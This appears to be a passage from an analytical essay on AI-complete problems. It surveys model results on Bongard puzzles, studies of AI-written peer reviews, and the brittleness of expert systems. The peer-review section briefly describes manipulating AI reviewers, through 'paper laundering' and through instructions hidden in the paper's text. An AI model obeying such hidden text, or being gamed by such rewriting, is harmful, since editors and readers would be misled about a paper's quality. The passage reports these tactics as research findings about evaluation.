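| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

For comparison, 20 people recruited online tried every problem except the first, which served as the example in the instructions. They solved 47 percent on average. The best participant solved 68 problems, and the top five averaged about 63.

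The online participants were probably not trying very hard, since they spent an average of 49 seconds on a problem before skipping it. In an earlier laboratory study, university students could not skip a problem until two minutes had passed. The five students who worked through the whole set solved an average of 42 of the 49 problems, while the online participants averaged 20 of the first 49. Human ability on these puzzles is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, and "the human average" of 47 percent reflects casual effort more than ability.

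The gap between o1 and the casual human average is small overall but large on some types of problem. On problems about spatial relations, people solved 46 percent and o1 solved 17 percent. On problems about a geometric concept, such as convex versus concave shapes, o1 solved 77 percent and people solved 54 percent. o1 failed 31 problems that most people solved, and solved 16 that most people did not. None of the 20 people got credit for the problem on convex and concave shapes, perhaps because some saw the difference but did not know how to express it.

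If the puzzles mainly measured a single general ability, people and machines would probably find roughly the same ones difficult. The results look more like the product of several separate skills, in which people and machines have different strengths. The human results also weaken the link between the puzzles and general intelligence, since people, who have general intelligence by any definition, failed more than half the problems.

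Małkiński and colleagues also tested four proprietary and four open models, using several strategies for presenting the puzzles. The models had some success with the photographs of Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld but struggled with the original drawings. To test whether this was because models trained largely on photographs are bad at reading line drawings, the researchers used Bongard-RWR, which shows the original concepts in photographs. The models did badly on it too, so Małkiński and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lies in abstract visual reasoning generally and not in the style of the pictures.

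All these scores depend on judging whether a free-form answer matches the intended rule. In Wüst and colleagues' study, the automatic grader agreed with human experts on 91 percent of 696 sampled answers. That is accurate enough to rank the models, but grading errors could easily change a score by several problems. The grader may also reject a rule that separates the pictures if it is not the one Bongard intended.

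### What componential analysis supplies

Machines have done better than people on Bongard-OpenWorld. When the set came out in 2023, the best system chose the correct side 64 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for people. Vaishnav and Tammet (2025) reported 93.6 percent on 500 of the set's problems in *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, using Google's Gemini 2.0 and a method they call componential analysis.

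The method translates the puzzle into words, which these models reason with best. The model first writes a separate, detailed, structured description of each of the thirteen pictures. It then receives the descriptions, labeled "positive", "negative" or "query", and works out the rule and the answer from the text alone. The model is not told what to look for and writes each description without seeing the other pictures, so the descriptions cannot contain hints based on a comparison.

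Vaishnav and Tammet compared this with two other procedures. In one, the model saw all thirteen pictures at once. In the other, it summarized the rule in at most 20 words, then applied the summary to the query picture. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Dataset and model | All pictures at once | Rule first, then query | Componential analysis | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorld, Gemini 2.0 | 82.2 | 86.8 | 93.6 | 91.0 |
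| OpenWorld, GPT-4o | 80.0 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| HOI, Gemini 2.0 | 50.8 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| HOI, GPT-4o | 68.5 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 91.4 |

On the problems about people and objects, Gemini 2.0 did no better than chance when it was given all the pictures together. Descriptions helped a great deal, but both models still scored well below the human average.

The quality of the descriptions mattered more than the model that reasoned about them. Llama-Vision-11B, a small open model, scored 53.4 percent on Bongard-OpenWorld with its own descriptions and 84.2 percent with GPT-4o's. Phi-4, a language model that cannot process images, scored 92.0 percent with GPT-4o's descriptions, slightly above the human average. The paper that introduced Bongard-OpenWorld had also tried captions in 2023 but did not close the gap, which it attributed to the captioning models of the time.

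A program that cannot see can therefore match people on this set if another program describes the pictures for it. Bongard-OpenWorld is thus weak evidence about visual intelligence, though a fair test of whether a system can compare thirteen descriptions. As Vaishnav and Tammet acknowledge, the method should also work much less well on the original problems, because geometric and topological rules may be hard to put into words. A good description will mention the wedding in a wedding photograph but may omit which way the neck of a dumbbell shape runs.

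### Seeing or reasoning

Several researchers have concluded from results like these that the models fail because they do not perceive the images properly. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Bongard-LOGO. GPT-4o chose the correct side for 62 percent of the problems when it had only the images, and for 73 percent when it first described each image and then used both the images and its descriptions.

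They also read the model's reasoning on 100 problems and attributed each wrong answer to the first step that went wrong. With images alone, 32 of the 38 errors came from misperceiving a picture and 6 from faulty reasoning. With descriptions, 13 of the 27 errors came from misperception and 14 from faulty reasoning.

This supports the view that poor perception is the larger problem, but the method of counting exaggerates it. An answer that begins with a misread picture counts as a perceptual error even if the model would have failed to find the rule anyway. Reasoning errors rose from 6 to 14 once the model perceived the pictures better, which suggests that this happened quite often. Writing descriptions also gives the model more steps to think, so better perception may not account for the whole gain.

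In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) compare language models given symbolic versions of Bongard-LOGO drawings with vision-language models given the images. They could use symbolic versions because every drawing comes with the program that produced it. Vaishnav and Tammet also conclude that the bottleneck is in how the models represent pictures.

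The opposing evidence comes from the numbers that a vision-language model converts each picture into before it starts to answer. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* measures how well a simple classifier, which only multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, can sort the pictures of a Bongard problem. Most of the models tested did no better than this classifier. If the numbers already contain the information needed to sort the pictures, a wrong answer is not a failure to see in the ordinary sense.

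Besides asking models for the rule, Wüst and colleagues told them which two properties to look for and had them classify the drawings one at a time. In problem 16, spirals turn one way on the left and the other way on the right. When asked about a single spiral, o1 and GPT-4o were right exactly half the time, and GPT-4o and Claude answered "clockwise" to nearly everything. These models could not see the difference, so they could not have solved the problem by reasoning. Only 5 of the 20 human participants solved it, so noticing the direction is not so easy for people either, although Wüst and colleagues call spirals elementary.

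In problem 8, the shapes on one side are at the right of their frames, and those on the other side are at the left. Eighteen of the 20 people solved it, and all eight models failed on all three tries. Seven of the eight models could still recognize the property, since they were right every time Wüst and colleagues asked where the shape was in a single drawing. But the models' answers to the full problem were about distorted shapes, symmetry and curved lines instead.

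The models often had trouble choosing between ideas as well as producing them. When Wüst and colleagues asked o1 for 20 possible rules per problem, the list included the correct rule for 72 of the 100 problems. When o1 had to give a single answer, it solved only 44. Both counts required two successful tries out of three. To pick the right rule from a list, a model must check each candidate against the twelve drawings, which again depends on seeing them accurately.

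There may be no general answer to whether failures on Bongard problems come from seeing or from reasoning. In most tasks, a solver can describe a scene first and then reason about it, but in a Bongard problem the solver needs a possible rule to know what to describe, and gets ideas for rules by looking. A person who suspects that necks matter will look at the drawings again and see them differently. Componential analysis rules out this second look, but it works on Bongard-OpenWorld because the first description usually contains what matters.

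### Combining programs with language

Langenfeld and colleagues built a system in which a vision-language model proposes twelve rules for each problem and a second component, the verifier, checks each rule against the pictures. For every rule, the model writes short Python programs meant to sort the pictures by that rule. If a program sorts at least 90 percent of the practice pictures correctly, the system uses it to classify pictures it has held back. If no program reaches that threshold, the model judges the pictures itself, writing out its reasoning.

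Problem 11, which has elongated shapes on one side and compact shapes on the other, shows why the programs need adjusting. A common measure of compactness is 4π*A*/*P*<sup>2</sup>, where *A* is the area of a shape and *P* is its perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square about 0.79, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide about 0.26. The measure is easy to program, but nobody knows in advance which score should separate compact shapes from elongated ones. The model therefore gives only a range for this cutoff, and a standard search procedure finds the best value in 15 steps.

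The system solved 51 of the 99 problems with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 44 for Claude alone. With GPT-4o, it solved 31, compared with 24 for GPT-4o alone. When the model already had the rule, programs classified pictures more accurately than written reasoning did on spatial problems (79 percent against 74), but less accurately on conceptual ones (86 percent against 90). A program can easily compute whether one shape is above another, but it is hard to write one that recognizes a letter A in any handwriting.

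Langenfeld and colleagues point out that 51 is above the human average of 47 in Wüst and colleagues' study, and believe that no earlier system had passed that average. The students in the laboratory are a more demanding comparison. They averaged 42 on problems 2 to 50, of which the system solved 33, according to the published answers. Each request to the model also included the correct rules for three other problems, which people were not given.

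Two people judged every answer in this study, and both had to accept it. Including the first problem, one accepted 56 answers and the other 58, but they agreed on only 52. For the triangles of problem 6, the system required a triangle or a triangular element with a corner pointing up or down. Only one judge accepted this. The condition about the corner may well be true of all six drawings, but no person would have mentioned it.

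Some of the remaining failures involved combining concepts. In problem 75, a triangle lies on the inner side of a curved line. In earlier problems, the models could recognize triangles and tell inward curves from outward ones, but the system never proposed a rule that combined the two correctly. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) also combines vision-language models with programs. Its programs are logical ones that a person can read and check.

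### Published answers

Bongard's problems have been in print since 1967, and Foundalis's website has all hundred of them with their solutions. The models' training data very likely included both the problems and the solutions. This could spoil the test, because a model that has memorized that problem 16 is about spirals does not have to work out the answer.

In tests by Wüst and colleagues, o1 solved 44 problems but passed two further tests on only 14 of them: proposing the correct rule when asked for a list, and sorting all twelve drawings correctly when told the rule. This looks suspicious, since it seems odd that a model could find a rule but not apply it. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the overall impression of the drawings, but remembering the solutions would have the same effect.

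Other results show that remembering the list of answers would not help much by itself. In the trials with 100 choices, every model had the complete list. This raised o1's score from 43 to 57 and Claude's from 31 to 37, but GPT-4o's fell from 25 to 23. To benefit from memory, a model would need to connect each rule with its drawings.

Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorization by swapping the two sides, so that examples of the rule became counterexamples. Accuracy hardly changed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83.5 to 83.8 percent) or GPT-4o, and the researchers concluded that memorization does not fully explain the models' performance. But the models were told the rule in both versions and only had to classify pictures, so the test shows only that they had not memorized which drawing goes on which side. Memory would help most in finding the rule, which the test did not measure.

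New drawings of the old concepts, as in Bongard-RWR, prevent a model from recognizing the pictures, but it could still rely on a remembered list of likely rules. The cleanest test would use newer models and concepts that were invented after those models were trained and kept off the web. The systems in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations before GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Models have improved so much at perceiving pictures since then that the old scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

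## Reviewing scientific articles

Reviewing scientific articles requires a great deal of background knowledge, unlike solving Bongard problems, which requires almost none. In peer review, a journal's editor usually asks two or more specialists to report on an article's strengths and faults and to advise whether to publish it. Computer scientists also publish much of their best work through large annual conferences, which review papers in a similar way.

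In 2017 the journalist Nick Stockton wrote a *Wired* article titled "If AI Can Fix Peer Review in Science, AI Can Do Anything", and peer review has since appeared in lists of AI-complete problems. Taken literally, the title means that a machine able to do peer review could do every other task. One argument for this is that an article can be about anything, so a reviewer who always knew whether its findings were true could answer any question that somebody could write up as a finding. But reviewers also reject papers for thin evidence or dull questions, so a rejection does not show that the finding is false.

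The argument that reviewing requires general intelligence is based on how many abilities it combines. A reviewer has to work out what the researchers did and whether their conclusions follow, and check the mathematics and statistics. The reviewer also has to know the literature well enough to tell whether the result is new and whether the cited papers support it, and to judge whether the result matters.

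Checking a result may take less ability than producing it. A solution to an NP problem is quick to check even when it is slow to find, and mathematicians can often follow a proof that they could not have found themselves. Reviewers cannot check a result's importance in the same way, because a paper contains no proof that its result will matter.

### How far human reviewers agree

Experts often disagree about whether a paper should be accepted, which complicates judging a machine reviewer by whether its verdicts match theirs. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, measured this disagreement in 2021 by sending a random 10 percent of submissions to two separate committees, without telling either committee about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the 882 of these papers that were still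 under review when the first reports came out.

The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. On average they accepted 22.7 percent. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) = 0.351,

or 35.1 percent of them. About half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6 percent) did not get past the other. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 had given similar results, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers.

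Some of these papers were borderline, and the committees had marked many of them as such. Disagreement falls to 16.0 percent if a borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a borderline rejection as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. In a survey at the same conference, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

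*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated the same disagreement rate for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) without sending any paper out twice. Its model treats each score as a mixture of the paper's quality and the reviewer's noise, draws scores for two simulated committees, and converts them into decisions with a formula fitted to real decisions. For 2017 to 2025, the two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no clear trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The model probably somewhat overstates reviewers' consistency. When Huang tested it against the NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, but the actual rate was 26.6 percent.

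Because experts disagree so much, matching their decisions is a poor test for a machine. NeurIPS committees reject most papers, so a program that rejected everything without reading it would have agreed with one committee on 76.6 percent of the 882 papers and with the other on 77.9 percent. This is about as often as the two committees agreed with each other, which was on 77.0 percent. The program would still have been far less useful than the committees, because it would never have found a paper worth publishing.

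Researchers have therefore looked for other standards. They have asked authors and editors which reviews are better, planted errors in papers to see who finds them, and compared machines' preferences with those of experts when the experts agree.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place in late 2025 at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labeled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

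The organizers built a multi-step system because earlier studies had found that simply asking a language model for a review gives poor results. The system first converts the paper from PDF into text with markup for equations and tables, and the model receives both versions. The model then reviews the paper in five stages, checking for problems with its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. At each stage, it also sees the results of the earlier ones. It can run Python code when it checks evaluations and correctness, for example to test a formula, and it can search the web when it assesses significance.

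After these stages the model compiles a first review, checks it for unsupported claims, missing details and conflicts with the paper, and writes the final version. A separate automatic check looked for problems such as a review that revealed who the authors were, and a person inspected the results. The organizers also inspected the output for the first 30 percent of papers by hand before processing the rest. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI covered the cost by donating computing credits.

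Authors and committee members returned 2,009 questionnaires about AI reviews and 3,825 about human reviews. They rated statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Biswas and colleagues compared the average ratings on nine criteria, and AI reviews scored higher on six. The table shows the five criteria on which AI reviews led by the most and the three on which human reviews scored higher.

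| Criterion | AI reviews' lead over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Overall thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
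| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

The AI reviews seemed to be better at finding mistakes in the papers but also to contain more mistakes themselves. Overall, 53.9 percent of respondents found them useful and 20.2 percent did not. Among committee members, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had found problems that a human would have had difficulty catching. On whether it had missed points that a human would probably have caught, 49.4 percent agreed and 14.0 percent disagreed. Only 13.8 percent of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

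These are opinions from volunteers, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, or one for every 40 papers. They favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because those reviews came without a score. Authors could treat the AI's criticism as advice, whereas a human reviewer's score could lead to rejection. This would not explain why committee members also favored the AI reviews.

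### AI reviews against well-paid experts

Conference reviewers are unpaid and often overworked, so an AI review might beat theirs without matching what an expert can do with enough time and incentive. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with stronger human ones. It uses 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that Harvard University's Institute for Quantitative Social Science set up to give researchers comments on drafts before journal submission. The service picks its reviewers carefully and pays them well. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

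Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once under each of two conditions. In the first, it received the anonymized paper and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, but no tools. In the second, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review.

The main judge was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Before receiving any reviews of a paper, it listed the topics on which a review of that paper could be judged, so that reviews of a paper without figures would not be scored on figures. It then compared the AI review with the human one on those topics. Former editors of major journals also compared a sample of the pairs, without knowing which review was the AI's.

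The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers' rate. King and Worthington had expected the AI to do better only in some areas, as in earlier research. They cite two recent journal studies with conflicting results. In one, on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal without knowing which ones came from AI, and they preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

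The lower rate of incorrect claims contrasts with AAAI-26, where respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones. The systems and fields differ, and King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript, while the AAAI-26 figure reflects respondents' impressions. The newer model may also make fewer mistakes.

Heng Li, a computational biologist, disputes the conclusion. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), he objects that AI models' reasoning is similar, so one model's preference for another's review proves little. The former editors who judged the reviews had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so he thinks they could not tell whether a review had any scientific depth.

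King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. They used a judge model from a different company, tested whether style explained the result by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. These precautions guard against a bias toward AI prose and against fluent but unfounded criticism, but two language models could still favor the same kinds of criticism. Li's point about the editors is harder to answer. The obvious remedy is to give the authors both reviews without labels and ask which one helped more, since nobody knows a paper better. However, authors may prefer the review that asks for less work. Li admits this but considers a long review that misses the central scientific problem far worse.

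Li finds mixed results in the few studies that used authors or reviewers as judges. In one, authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness, but authors at AAAI-26 preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. His summary, that authors and reviewers generally consider human reviews better, is therefore stronger than his evidence. His more persuasive complaint is that nobody has tested AI reviews under normal journal conditions, where authors must answer every comment. Authors could ignore suggestions at AAAI-26, but having to reply in writing to each of thirty suggestions would be a burden.

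The rapidPeer comparison is good evidence that machines can read a paper and advise its authors as well as experts do, but it does not test whether they can judge if a paper is good enough for a particular journal, which is what an editor needs a reviewer to do. The service tells its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on that judgment. These instructions suit a machine, which can comment on every page without getting tired.

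### Similar reviews and inflated scores

Li cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) as evidence for his claim that AI models think alike. Baumann and colleagues analyzed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, where reviewers could use AI. A detection program had labeled 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. They represented each review's content and wording as a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched.

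AI-generated reviews of different papers resembled one another slightly more than the other reviews did (average similarity 0.486 versus 0.467). The difference was much larger when the researchers generated their own reviews of 60 papers. For reviews of different papers, similarity was 0.470 among human reviews, 0.553 among Claude's and 0.646 among OpenAI's GPT-5.1's. For reviews of the same paper, it was 0.811 among humans and 0.882 among the AI reviewers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while every stock phrase in the human reviews appeared for less than 1 percent of papers.

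Baumann and colleagues see the similarity among AI reviews as a loss, because an editor asks several reviewers in the hope that they will notice different things. Beygelzimer and colleagues had described disagreement between human committees mainly as noise. Both can be right, since reviewers may differ because one knows about a relevant experiment or because one was in a hurry. Similarity is a fault only to the extent that it replaces useful disagreement. Agreement is a good sign when four reviewers all report the same real error, but not when they all ask stock questions that would fit any paper. Similarity also matters less at a conference like AAAI-26, which added a single AI review to several human ones, than it would if an editor replaced a whole panel with copies of one model.

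AI reviewers were also more generous than human reviewers. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while Claude gave 6.1 and GPT-5.1 gave 7.3. The AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human scores, so an editor could not correct them just by subtracting a few points. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about the order and spacing of the papers, and 0 would mean no relation.) The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another. At NeurIPS in 2021, the average scores of the two human committees had a correlation of 0.59, although averaging over several reviewers raises such figures.

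Two weaker models did even worse. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had the open models Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B review 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average score of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models saw only the text, their average scores for every group of papers were between 7.0 and 7.2.

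Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper, using 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-generated review. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged human scores reached 0.822 and averaged AI scores 0.710.

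This supports the view that AI scores are less informative, though the comparison favors the human reviewers. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and most reviews were not AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more opinions and was less noisy. The decision-makers also saw the scores and may have given human reviews more weight than ones that looked machine-written. AUC here measures agreement with ICLR's decisions, which Huang estimates would often be different with other reviewers.

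Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score without doing more research. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source file of a paper and an AI review of it, and told it to rewrite the paper. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average, which they attribute to changes in style rather than scientific content. They call this "paper laundering" and point out that it breaks no conference rule, unlike hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in the text. Good writing also sways human reviewers, sometimes rightly, because a clearer paper is a better one. But authors have to guess what human reviewers will like, while an author with access to the same AI reviewer can keep rewriting until the score goes up.

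### Finding planted errors

Researchers can avoid most of the arguments about judges by planting errors in a paper, because they then know what is wrong with it. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that AI review systems should help human reviewers find errors, not imitate what they write. They made 1,164 altered copies of 257 published AI papers, inserting one contradiction into each copy. To measure how serious each contradiction was, they had a model map the paper's argument by linking each claim or piece of evidence to whatever it supports. A contradiction in a main claim has distance 0, and one several links away counts as less serious. Review systems found serious contradictions more often than less serious ones.

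Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted four types of error in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. The mathematical errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an equation with different physical units on each side. The numerical errors ranged from a changed second decimal place to percentages that add up to more than 100. Some citation errors misquoted a value slightly, and others reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The fourth type, general errors, included typos, results that did not fit the described method, and abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper.

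The researchers planted 357 errors and tested twelve systems. The table shows the percentage of errors that some of these systems found, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. The first three are single models given long, detailed instructions. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, received the same instructions. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies and has separate modules for each type of error.

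| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
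| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 machine learning conference reviews, found almost no flaws, even in machine learning papers. Writing something that reads like a review is evidently a different skill from finding what is wrong with a paper, which supports Teo and colleagues' case against imitation.

Results also depended heavily on the instructions. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. The detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3 percent but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Claude Code ran no programs on the astrophysics papers when given the one-sentence prompt, but wrote 21 substantial scripts to check their numbers and formulas when given the detailed one.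 A low score may therefore mean that a model did not look for errors, rather than that it was unable to find them. Alharbi found the same with the two weaker models, which caught 12.1 percent of 145 planted errors when writing an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when the prompt included an extra sentence instructing them to check the paper's claims.

A reviewer that complains about everything can find many errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems other than the small specialized models, fewer than 10 percent of the complaints were clearly false. Mathematical complaints were much less reliable, and across the stronger systems 30 percent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified these complaints, so the figures may include its errors.

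No human reviewers took this test, so it does not directly show that machines check mathematics and numbers as well as experts, but the indirect evidence that they do is fairly strong. The AI reviews' biggest advantage at AAAI-26 was finding technical errors, and Li, who opposes AI reviewing, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors. Few human reviewers have time to recalculate a paper's numbers, whereas Claude Code did so and found 91 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. The models in the test are also at least a generation behind the best current ones.

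The systems had more trouble with citations, partly because they lacked knowledge. Single models found far more of the false citations in machine learning than in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have more knowledge of the machine learning literature, and that more of the planted errors there were obvious to anyone familiar with the field, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. Skepthical must fetch and read each cited paper, which gave it a large lead in astrophysics but none in machine learning. Claude Code could also have fetched the papers, but it never did in the astrophysics runs. These systems can easily look up references, so this weakness may go away once their designers require it. However, even Skepthical missed about half of the false citations in both fields, and the test did not cover the larger question of whether a result is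 new.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their test because these have no clear right answers. Human reviewers find them particularly hard to judge. When the two NeurIPS committees chose outstanding papers from the 882 for talks and special mention, one picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases where experts agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments, then asked experienced researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

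Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed 53 percent of the time about which of two proposals was better, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was 68 percent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate human agreement on these at 77 percent. They took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and counted how often the proposal that the benchmark lists as better got the higher score.

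Language models had to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would give a score with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 percentage points, so even Fable 5's score is less than two standard deviations above chance. It did better, 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it.

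Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time, so doing well on such tests does not seem to give a model the experts' taste in research. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might change both sets of answers. The test also uses proposals from one small field, all written by a single model. It measures agreement with researchers who may favor the same fashionable ideas, so a model that disagrees with them could in principle be right.

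Written comments from AAAI-26 are further evidence of this weakness. The most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of the big picture, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. A reviewer can read a paper carefully and still fail to judge it, for example by treating a missing comma as seriously as a missing control experiment. In this respect, current AI systems are more like a diligent junior colleague than an experienced editor, though human experts judge importance too inconsistently to set a firm standard.

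Machines do some parts of reviewing better than others. They now read papers and advise authors about as well as experts do, and they probably check calculations at least as well. Their knowledge of the literature varies by field, and whether they can judge importance is still disputed. Agreement among experts cannot settle that dispute by itself, because experts can agree and be wrong. A better test would be to have machines and experts rank the same new proposals, then to fund some that each side rejected and check several years later which proposals had led to something useful.

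## Coping with unfamiliar situations

Lists of AI-complete problems usually include dealing with unexpected circumstances while solving any real-world problem. A reviewer of scientific articles knows that the next job will be another article, but this task is not limited to one kind of situation. Designers cannot store the right responses in advance, because any situation they anticipate is no longer unexpected. This makes the task the closest of the listed problems to general intelligence, but also hard to test, since developers can prepare for any test they have seen.

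### Expert systems

Early evidence that coping with unfamiliar situations was a separate problem came from expert systems, which companies bought in large numbers in the 1980s. An expert system contains hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that its builders collected from specialists. MYCIN, a forerunner developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's medical faculty.

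Programs built for one kind of case can fail absurdly on others. The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and R. V. Guha gave the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. If someone answers its questions as though a rusty old car were the patient, it may diagnose measles, because the car has reddish-brown spots and a rule connects such spots with measles. No rule checks that the patient is a living thing, because no dermatologist would think to mention it.

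John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out a similar gap within medicine. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the treatment ended. MYCIN's rules matched drugs to bacteria and contained nothing about what happens to a sick person during treatment.

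Engineers call such programs brittle. Adding a rule about cars would fix one case and leave countless others. Lenat's solution was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, much like the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Language models have since picked up much of the same knowledge from text, and any current one can tell that a car doesn't have measles. The brittleness in these examples came from missing knowledge, and supplying it largely fixed the problem. The examples don't show what a machine does when nothing it has learned fits the situation.

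### Driving

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, is often cited for the view that driving is AI-complete. In an interview at TED in April 2022, he admitted that self-driving had been harder than he expected. He argued that roads are designed for human eyes and brains, so a self-driving car has to match both.

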